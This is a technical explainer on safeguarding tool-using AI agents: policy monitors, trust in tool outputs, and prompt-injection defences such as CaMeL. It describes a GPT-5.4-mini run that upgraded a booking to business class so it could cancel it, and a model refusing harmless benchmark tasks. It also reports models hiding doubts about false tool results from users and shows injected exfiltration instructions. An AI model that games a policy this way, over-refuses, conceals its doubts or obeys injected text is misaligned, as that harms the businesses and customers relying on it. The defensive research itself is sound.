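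| Method | Airline: success | Airline: conformance | Retail: success | Retail: conformance | Toolathlon: success | Toolathlon: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 52.0% | 82.0% | 46.5% | 87.7% | 11.6% | 55.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 54.0% | 82.0% | 38.6% | 86.8% | 9.3% | 69.8% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 86.0% | 37.7% | 88.6% | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| ABC | 50.0% | 84.0% | 29.8% | 88.6% | 4.7% | 65.1% |
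| Soteria | 88.0% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 18.6% | 100% |

Soteria reached 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark, and no alternative exceeded 93%. Its success rate also beat the best alternative's each time, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

The 100% is less surprising than it looks because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the formal rules, and the researchers used the same rules to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. The figure therefore shows that the monitor works as designed, but not how often the agents broke the original policy.

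Conformance also means little on its own. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec had a conformance of 93% and a success rate of zero. If tasks completed in breach of a rule also count, Opus finished 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without protection and only 18.6% with Soteria. The airline and retail results support the conclusion by He and colleagues that safety and usefulness need not be traded off, but on Toolathlon both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without protection.

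Much of the retail gain came from Opus making required changes more often, and had little to do with blocking. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made a change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that named the next call and its arguments, it always made the change.

The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks.

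| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| The same, plus the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verification alone changed little. Even with a verified plan, Gemini broke a rule in more than 40% of tasks, so verifying a plan doesn't prevent violations if the agent can ignore it. The monitor made the largest difference. Gemini completed 62% of tasks with or without it, but without it many of those runs broke a rule. He et al. didn't test the monitor without a plan, so nobody knows how much of the final result that much simpler system would achieve.

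Soteria's lead over other monitors is also uncertain for weaker models. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, using three attempts per plan instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

Planning raises the cost of conversations with many turns, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without protection. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 against $0.97.

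### What the guarantee depends on

Verifying a plan, like checking a proof in Lean, shows only that it satisfies the formal statement it was checked against. The guarantee would be of little use to the airline if the rules didn't express its policy, if the contracts described its tools incorrectly, or if the policy concerned things that the log of calls doesn't record.

Language models do not reliably write such rules correctly. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote planning problems that were formally valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. People corrected Soteria's rules, but the published list still contains at least one mistake. The airline's policy offers compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One rule requires that the flight was cancelled or delayed, and another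 requires that the amount is $100 or $50 per passenger. No rule ties the amount to whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay a family of five $500 for a delay, twice what the policy allows, without breaking either rule.

The contracts have to be true because the proof assumes every postcondition holds. The monitor tests postconditions as the agent works, but it checks only what the tool returns, so neither the proof nor the monitor detects a false "not flown" from the stale departures database.

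The log records tool calls but not the conversation. τ-bench's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes, and none of Soteria's 24 airline rules covers this. A developer could make confirmation checkable by turning it into a tool call. The host would show the customer the details and a button, and a rule could require the button press before a cancellation. Politeness, or an honest explanation of the refund terms, is much harder to turn into a tool call.

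### A harmful run that satisfies every rule

An agent can also obey all 24 rules and still defeat their purpose. The benchmark's full policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the customer has insurance. Suppose a customer has a five-day-old economy booking with no insurance, and the flights are running normally. The agent should refuse to cancel. Instead, it does this:

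| Call | Return or change | Rules on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Look up reservation | Economy, no insurance | None |
| Look up customer | One saved credit card | None |
| Change cabin | Economy becomes business, and the card is charged | The payment method is in the customer's profile, and only the cabin changes |
| Look up reservation | Business | None |
| Has it flown? | No | None |
| Cancel reservation | Booking cancelled | No flight has flown, and the latest look-up shows business class |

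The airline loses a booking that its policy was meant to protect, even though each call follows the published rules. A plan with the same steps should also pass the static checks, as long as it tests for business class before it cancels.

The example resembles a real run in which GPT-5.4-mini, working without protection, upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The run got full marks on τ²-bench, although according to He and colleagues the policy doesn't permit this workaround. They say Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent never checked whether a flight had flown. But once the agent makes that check and looks up the reservation again, no rule blocks the cancellation. The monitor's error messages might even prompt the agent to do this, since they name the missing condition.

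The airline could forbid the agent from cancelling any booking whose cabin it has changed in the same run. That rule takes one line of logic, but each conversation starts a new log, so a customer could upgrade in one conversation and cancel in the next. A better rule would use the cabin in the original booking, which the host can read from the database.

Someone has to find a loophole before writing a rule against it, and the tool contracts can help. The airline can give a planner a booking that the policy says should not be cancelled, set "cancelled" as the goal and let the planner search for any sequence of permitted calls that reaches it. If the contract for the cabin tool lists its effect on the ticket, the planner will find the upgrade within a few steps. Staff can then decide whether each route is a legitimate exception or a gap in the rules.

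## Deciding how far to trust what a tool returns

A tool call can satisfy every contract and policy rule and still return something false. For example, if the departures database is four hours behind, the flight-status tool returns "not flown" for a plane that has already left. If the customer has also written, "I'm at the hotel in Madrid now," the core has good reason to believe that the plane has left. It then has to decide how much weight to give the customer's message and the tool's result.

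### When the core and the tool disagree

Suppose the core is right about a certain kind of question 90% of the time and the tool 80%, and that their errors are independent. If they give different answers, one of three things has happened:

- The core is right and the tool is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- The tool is right and the core is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

These add up to 0.28. Dividing each by 0.28 gives a probability of 0.64 that the core is right, 0.29 that the tool is right and 0.07 that neither is. The core should keep its answer, even though there is more than a one-in-three chance that the answer is wrong.

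The two rates must apply to the kind of question being asked. A core that gets 90% of geography questions right has no information about tonight's departures, so it should nearly always accept the tool's answer about them. The host can estimate the tool's rate from the tool beliefs it keeps.

The calculation also assumes that two wrong answers always differ and that errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two sources are both wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

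P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that both answers are wrong is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.056. The effect of a joint error depends on whether the two wrong answers match.

| | Independent errors, wrong answers differ | ρ = 0.3, wrong answers differ | ρ = 0.3, wrong answers match |
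|---|---|---|---|
| Core is right when they disagree | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tool is right when they disagree | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Neither is right when they disagree | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Both are wrong when they agree | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The last column is the most worrying, because an apparent confirmation is wrong 7% of the time and nothing prompts anyone to check it. Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

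The accuracy of a second source matters more than who built it, and choosing a second model from a different family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to infer from models' internal activations whether they accepted a claim. Under one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under the other method, that share rose slightly.

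Tools can share errors. If an airline's app and its flight-status tool both read the same departures database, and that database is wrong for four hours, they will agree with each other the whole time.

### How often agents accept false returns

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools. They took a correct output from each tool and changed only the part that mattered to the answer.

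For web search, the models answered 418 factual questions using results that another model had rewritten to support a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz being the current German chancellor. For the sub-agent, which was another language model, they requested document summaries, each of which contained one false main claim. For the code executor, they worked on 300 arithmetic problems while software multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor of up to two. In half the problems, the software also reversed the sign.

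The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model's final answer used the false content, out of all runs in which that content reached the model. The override rate is the same share for questions the model usually answered correctly without a tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
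| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results. The four smaller GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but they gave up the right answer about half the time on problems they could solve.

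A model that can answer 55% of the questions correctly by itself, and whose search tool is normally right, should usually defer to the tool when the two disagree. The models also had no way to detect that someone had altered the results, so these rates don't prove that they judged badly. Accepting a result that a model could have recognised as absurd is harder to excuse. When the search results gave the answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, models still adopted it in 12.6% of runs. They adopted 14.7% of the calculations with the wrong sign, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign, so they check plausibility, but not reliably.

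Models can also treat the same number very differently depending on where it comes from. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when they came from the user's message. However, a model without the executor also has to work out the answer itself, which may be why it adopts fewer false results.

Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did better on search, but still not well. On 90 of the questions, they had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. Their developers have since released newer models.

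Errors compound when a task needs two tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. The models solved about 98% of the tasks when the tools returned correct content. When both tools returned false content, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with web search.

### Doubts that never reach the user

The models often showed signs of doubt. They tended to make more calls, especially to the code executor, when returns were false. Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer used a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. The conflict figures are somewhat inflated because they also count remarks about rounding or formatting.

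Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that used false content included a warning to users that the tool might be wrong, and most of those warnings came from one model. Without that model, the figure was 1.5%. An airline therefore can't take the absence of a warning as a sign that the core had no doubts.

Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six of the models. "Compare" tells the model to check each tool result against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" tells the model to look for independent evidence by a different method if a result conflicts with what it knows. "Disclose" tells the model to report competing claims to the user and explain which one it used.

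| Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of false search results | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Adoption of false summaries | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Adoption of false calculations | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy with correct search results | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy with correct summaries | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
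| Accuracy with correct calculations | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

"Verify" is the best default, because it makes models accept fewer false returns without making them worse at using correct ones. "Compare" does more against false search results and summaries, but it can make a model much worse at using correct results. Qwen3-30B, a small model, fell from 90.7% to 71.5% on questions where the search results were correct. With "compare", false search results reached that model in only about half of its runs, down from 90%, so it had probably stopped searching on many questions.

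Other remedies were less effective. Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, and it requires knowing which results to label. Further training on examples of resisting false results lowered adoption in one model but raised it in two others. Training that directly rewarded resistance lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points.

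A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could tell almost perfectly whether a model had just accepted a correct or a false calculation, so the activations held information that the model did not use in its answer. Yang and colleagues tried to use this information by shifting the activations in the direction associated with false returns. A small shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on false returns from 23% to 29%. The largest shift cut its accuracy on correct returns from 100% to 10%.

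### When a tool is worse than no tool

A false tool result matters less if later results correct it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The agents' instructions and available actions stayed the same, but their searches returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. The researchers scored each answer out of 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

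Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 44.8 with correct evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8. Both models would therefore have done much better with search switched off than with a search tool that always returned misleading evidence. Qwen would also have done much better with no calculator than with a faulty one. But when only the first search returned misleading evidence and later ones worked, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1.

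These models are old, and persistent misinformation is an extreme test, but comparing results against a run with no evidence is still worth copying. An airline that tests its agent only with a working database learns how much the database helps, but not whether the agent would do better without the database when it is faulty.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rejecting suspicious evidence. Their filter repeated each search and accepted the result only if the two returns were similar. With 70% of the evidence corrupted, the filter raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.8. The difference probably reflects how well each model could answer without evidence, since Llama scored only 2.9 with no returns. The filter raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on questions that Qwen could usually answer from memory, but brought no gain on those it could never answer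 from memory.

Qwen's failed runs contained more early expressions of doubt than its successful ones, so the model could sound sceptical and still follow the misleading evidence.

### Protecting answers that were already right

Even a correct return can lead a model to a wrong answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The correct option combined the number 98,770 with an equivalent formula, and the model gave it a probability of 0.99. The model then ran Python, which confirmed both the number and the formula. It switched to the option with only the number, again with a probability of 0.99, because a single figure seemed more direct.

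Zhao and colleagues explain such errors in terms of how much authority a model gives to a tool. They use log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Let η be the log-odds of the correct answer before the tool call, ν the log-odds that the tool's evidence alone would support, and λ the tool's authority, from 0 to 1. The revised log-odds are

η + λ(ν − η)

If the core assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the tool's evidence supports it at 0.8, setting λ to one half lowers the probability to 0.86. The theorem generalises this to a tool whose support varies. The best λ is zero if η is at least as high as the tool's average support; otherwise, some positive λ reduces the expected error.

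The data fit this pattern. When one model's prior support for the correct answer exceeded the estimated support from the tool, 15.2% of runs turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with only 0.5% in the other cases. Support that starts higher can fall further, so Zhao and colleagues also shuffled the sizes of the changes among questions. By chance, the correct answer would have fallen below 50% in 6.1% of the high-support cases, but it did so in 15.3%. A stricter shuffle raised the chance figure to 10.2%, so part of the effect reflects which questions were in the high-support group.

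The theorem can't be applied directly during a run, because η depends on the correct answer and the core can't identify which answer that is. It can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore built CASE, an arbitration method that uses how settled each answer is.

1. The system answers the question once without tools and once with them.

2. For each run, it obtains the model's probabilities p(a) for the possible answers and calculates a certainty, where n is the number of options:

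   c = 1 + Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln n

   This is 1 if all the probability is on one answer and 0 if it is spread evenly.

3. Each run votes for its answer with a weight of c.

4. If the two sides disagree or the lead is small, the system runs the question again. In a disagreement, it gives the extra run to the side whose answer has less support. It stops when both sides agree by a sufficient margin or the budget runs out.

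Suppose a question has four options. The run without tools gives its answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, so its certainty is 0.88. The run with tools gives a different answer 0.70 and each of the others 0.10, so its certainty is 0.32. With one run per side, the answer without tools wins.

Zhao and colleagues tested CASE on three models. When the answers with and without tools disagreed and only the one without tools was right, CASE kept it in 60% to 81% of cases. When only the answer with tools was right, CASE chose it in 51% to 71%. Its accuracy on all disagreements was only 34% to 39%, partly because both answers were often wrong.

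Certainty is also a weak signal in some of the worst cases. When the evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer, 98.2% of wrong answers still had a probability of at least 0.8. CASE also needs a list of possible answers and at least two runs, and it can't help with facts that only the tool could know, such as tonight's departures, which are better checked against a second database than against the core.

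### Bayesian control for coding agents

Coding agents can choose from several imperfect checks, each of which takes time. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that keeps an estimate of the probability that the current program is correct. It uses this estimate to decide whether to run another check, rewrite the program, submit it to the full test suite or stop.

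Suppose 40% of first drafts are correct, and a quick set of public tests passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If the draft passes, Bayes' rule gives

b = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.75

If it fails, b drops to 0.08. Rewriting changes the belief in a different way, because it may repair a wrong program or break a correct one. If the probabilities of these are p₀₁ and p₁₀, the new belief is

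b′ = b(1 − p₁₀) + (1 − b)p₀₁

The controller compares the expected value of each action. Suppose a correct program earns 100 points and running the full test suite deducts 60. Submitting then has an expected value of 100b − 60, where b is the probability that the program is correct. Running the public tests deducts 2 points, a review by another language model deducts 5 and a rewrite deducts 10.

- With a new draft, b is 0.40. Submitting would lose 20 on average. Running the public tests first is worth about 5, because the draft has a 48% chance of passing and is then worth submitting. The controller runs the tests.

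- After a pass, b is 0.75, and submitting is worth 15. Suppose the reviewer approves 80% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Asking it first is worth 16, because the controller can save the cost of the full suite if the reviewer objects. If the review cost 7, it wouldn't be worth it.

- After a failure, b is 0.08. If a rewrite repairs 30% of wrong programs and breaks 10% of correct ones, it raises b to 0.35. A draft with that belief is worth only about 4 after the cost of checking it, less than the price of the rewrite. The controller stops.

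Papamarkou and colleagues estimated these probabilities from earlier programs whose correctness they knew, and compared the controller with simpler rules on nine benchmarks and six models. When the full suite cost less than about a tenth of the value of a correct program, the best rule was to submit everything. At moderate costs, submitting whatever passed the public tests was usually enough. Bayesian control did best when the full suite cost about as much as a correct program was worth, or more. Part of that advantage arises because no belief can justify running a suite that costs more than 100, so a controller wins just by stopping.

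The controller needs accurate estimates of how reliable its checks are. On some bug-fixing tasks, the model reviewer's approval rate was more than 90 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones, but on other tasks it approved both at the same rate. The example above also treats the tests and the reviewer as independent. If both miss the same bugs, b will be too high after they agree, as it would be with any two sources that share errors.

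### What to do with a doubtful return

For the airline's flight-status tool, the host and the core can divide the work as follows.

1. Check the return for plausibility in code. The host can reject an arrival before the departure, or a status older than 30 minutes if the database supplies timestamps. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used code to check whether an agent's figures appeared in its tool returns and whether its totals were correct. Together with a second model that supervised the agent, this cut confidently wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with deliberately faulty tools. An earlier version had asked the second model to judge the answers directly, and it rejected 39 correct ones along with 46 wrong ones. But code can't detect missing data by recalculating a total from the rows it received. In one run, the agent correctly added up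 half of the rows and reported 32,000 when the true total was 48,750. The host should also compare the number of rows with a separate count.

2. Consult an independent source if the return conflicts with other evidence or if the next step is hard to undo. For the customer in Madrid, this might be the airport's own departures feed or the boarding records. Another model is a weaker choice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best reviewer from a different model caught 58% of factual errors, and on code nearly two thirds of one such reviewer's objections were wrong.

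3. Decide in advance what happens if the host rejects the return. The core can answer a general question from its own knowledge, but it has no such knowledge of a flight's status. It should then leave the booking alone and pass the customer to a member of staff.

4. Report the conflict. Since models so rarely do this unprompted, the host should add the message itself: "Our system shows that your flight hasn't left, but you've told us you're in Madrid. We're checking before we change anything."

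Checking tool results can reduce accuracy, because most results are correct and a check rejects some of them. Suppose 1% of search results are false, and a check catches 80% of these but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 results, it rejects 8 false ones and about 50 correct ones. If the core then answers from memory and is right 55% of the time, the system gives about 972 correct answers, compared with 990 if it accepted every result. With this fallback, the check improves accuracy only if more than about 5% of results are false. With an independent second source that is right 95% of the time, that threshold falls to about 0.3%.

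General warnings about unreliable tools can backfire, and sometimes an agent needs to be told to trust a tool instead. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator and were given its long reports either in full or as sections to look up. When they had to look up sections, some skipped the report and lost accuracy. Telling the agents that the report was authoritative stopped this, and GPT-5.2 regained its earlier accuracy.

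These sums count every wrong answer equally, but a wrongly cancelled booking costs the airline far more than a few minutes of staff time. The airline can therefore accept many false alarms before cancelling a booking, but very few when a customer only wants to know the gate.

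## Keeping untrusted content from steering the tools

An airline's agent may have to read a hotel's email before it can confirm a late arrival. A wrong date in the email is a false tool return, but the email could also contain an instruction, which the core may obey. This is prompt injection, where a model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from its user.

The host joins the user's request and every tool return into one sequence of tokens, and a language model can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from those it should ignore. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where users themselves try to make a model break its rules.

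### Why the risk comes from combinations of tools

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An airline's agent has all three if it can look up bookings, read incoming email and send email. Each tool is ordinary by itself, so a host that judges tools one at a time, which is how the Model Context Protocol's annotations describe them, won't detect the risk of combining them.

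The theft fails if the airline removes any one of the three. An agent that reads bookings and email but only answers the customer on screen can still leak data through routes that are easy to overlook, such as a web request, an image that loads from another site or a link for the customer to click. Vendors usually respond to a reported attack by closing the route the data took. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

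Theft requires all three capabilities, but other harm requires less. To get a customer's booking cancelled, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has the cancel tool. If the booking is eligible for cancellation, the tool's contract won't prevent this, because it doesn't check whether the customer asked to cancel.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a structural defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models with different privileges. CaMeL has three parts.

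1. The planner is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and it never reads what the tools return.

2. The extractor is a language model that reads untrusted text and turns it into a value of a fixed type, such as an email address. It has no tools.

3. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the calls. It labels every value with its provenance (the sources it came from) and with the people who may read it. Before each call, it runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call on the basis of the arguments and their labels.

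Suppose a customer asks, "Find the hotel's address in my messages and email them my arrival time." The planner might write:

```
messages = read_messages("hotel")
address  = extract("the hotel's email address", messages)
booking  = look_up("K7PQ2M")
send_email(to=address, body=booking.arrival)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter attaches these labels:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
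| `messages` | Inbox, untrusted | The customer |
| `address` | Inbox, by way of the extractor, untrusted | The customer |
| `booking` | The airline's database, trusted | The customer |

Suppose one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's passport details to a stranger. The program doesn't change, because the planner never receives that instruction. The extractor does receive it and may be influenced by it, but it can't call any tools, so at most it can put the wrong text in `address`.

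That can be enough. An attacker can write a message claiming that the hotel has a new email address, with no instruction to the agent at all. The extractor correctly reports the address it found, the interpreter runs the four calls the customer asked for, and the attacker learns when the customer will be away from home. Separating the two models protects the choice of calls but not the data that goes into them, so the airline also needs a data-flow rule:

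allow send_email(to, body) only if source(to) is trusted or to ∈ readers(body)

The interpreter now denies the last call, because the address came from the inbox and belongs to someone who isn't allowed to read the booking. It would deny the call even if the address were genuine. To complete the task, the planner has to get the address from a trusted source, such as the airline's list of partner hotels, or ask the customer to confirm it.

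### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. In the 2025 tests, CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

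CaMeL did less well in a newer test with a small model. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it on the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, it allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner would probably fix many of those 22, but it would help less with the 26, where the policies stopped work the user had requested.

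### Checking the plan in advance with CaMeLoT

CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, so an agent may do an hour of work before the interpreter denies the last step. CaMeL's policies also can't easily require that something happen later. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, as Soteria does, but uses model checking instead of theorem proving.

The first step is to translate the program into a finite-state machine. The hotel plan becomes six states: a start, one for each line and an end. An "if" becomes a fork, and a loop becomes a point where the machine can either repeat or exit, which keeps the number of states finite however many times the real loop runs.

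Each variable then gets a provenance label. Text the planner wrote into the program counts as trusted, while tool returns and the extractor's output normally count as tainted. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. If a value's trust depends on facts unknown before the run, CaMeLoT treats the value as tainted.

The rules are formulas in Computation Tree Logic, a formal language for statements about possible futures. AG φ means that φ is true in every state on every path, or "always φ". AF φ means that every path eventually reaches a state where φ is true. An airline could write:

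AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG(cancel_for_exchange ⇒ AF(book_new_trip))

The first is the part of the email rule that depends on the address's source. The second would protect the customer who wanted to exchange Madrid for Rome, because it rejects any plan that could cancel the old trip and then stop. The guarantee covers only the plan, so a tool can still fail during the run.

If a plan can break a rule, the model checker returns a counterexample, a path that breaks the rule. For the hotel plan, the steps in the path are to read the messages, extract a tainted address, look up the booking and send the email. Software turns this path into feedback in English, and the planner tries again, perhaps with an address from the partner list. The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

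### CaMeLoT's results and false alarms

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts that exist only during a run, such as who can open a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies at runtime.

On the same 97 tasks without attacks, CaMeLoT passed 51 working plans and blocked 24. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, and each blocked some that the other completed. Only 42 tasks passed both, so a system that applied both checks in sequence would have finished fewer than half. That result overstates the loss, because the researchers had switched off repair except for unsupported code. They don't report how often a counterexample leads to a working plan, so the benefit of repair is unknown.

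CaMeLoT's design causes many false alarms. It taints every calendar entry, even those the user wrote, because the author is unknown before the run. It also leaves out the conditions on forks and loops. If the hotel plan checked the address against the partner list before sending anything, the model checker would still treat the address as tainted and reject the plan. For the same reason, CaMeLoT couldn't use the test "hours is at most 24" to prove the airline's 24-hour rule, though Soteria can.

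Nikolaou and colleagues ran a small, separate test of the temporal rules. They wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as requiring approval before it disconnects a computer, and built one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test confirms the difference in design but doesn't measure how often that difference matters.

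A safe plan can still fail to do what the user asked, so CaMeLoT can have a language model derive extra rules from the request. The model only picks from ten fixed forms, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code writes the formula. On AgentDojo, the model identified exactly the right actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. The fixed forms matter most for weak models. When models wrote formulas directly, only 182 of GPT-4.1 nano's 655 were valid, compared with 493 of Haiku's 494.

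### When several agents exchange data

An airline may divide the work among several agents, with an orchestrator assigning the jobs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in this arrangement even if every agent runs CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Somebody has planted text in the applicant database with an instruction to also send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the text as untrusted, and their plans don't change. The orchestrator then asks a third agent to send the summary to Julie and pastes the summary into the request. The third agent treats that request as its user's own instruction, so its planner reads the planted text and adds an email to the outside address.

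Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, boundary laundering is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two fields. One holds the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part depends on a tool's output. The other holds data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. The data keeps its labels, so the receiving agent's policies still apply.

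The test used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs per model in each configuration. The table shows the attack success rate without CaMeL, and the share of the 97 ordinary tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
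| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents did so through boundary laundering. The tests used no data-flow policies, which are needed to stop planted addresses, so they provide no evidence about how multi-CaMeL handles those attacks.

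They describe the loss in task performance as modest for the strongest models, which is fair for Fable 5 but not for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% on 45 of the 97 harmless tasks. It refused the other 52, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5 went from 84 completed tasks to 64, on a benchmark where no attack had worked against it in the first place.

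Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. Sometimes an agent asked for one machine's records and got another's, and the fixed program continued with the wrong ones. The planner must also write code to process tool outputs it will never read, so developers have to describe the format of every output in advance.

A task can count as a success even when the agent does it poorly. In one, the user wants to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. Under multi-CaMeL, the planner wrote the feedback before the agent had opened either site, and praised the "clean design" of a page that consisted of two sentences and an injected instruction. It could have asked the extractor for an opinion instead. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as a successful defence that also completed the task.

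### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Some methods mark the untrusted parts and reward the model for following only instructions outside them. The agent can then still change its plan after each result, which CaMeL doesn't allow, but the training can't guarantee that it will ignore every injected instruction.

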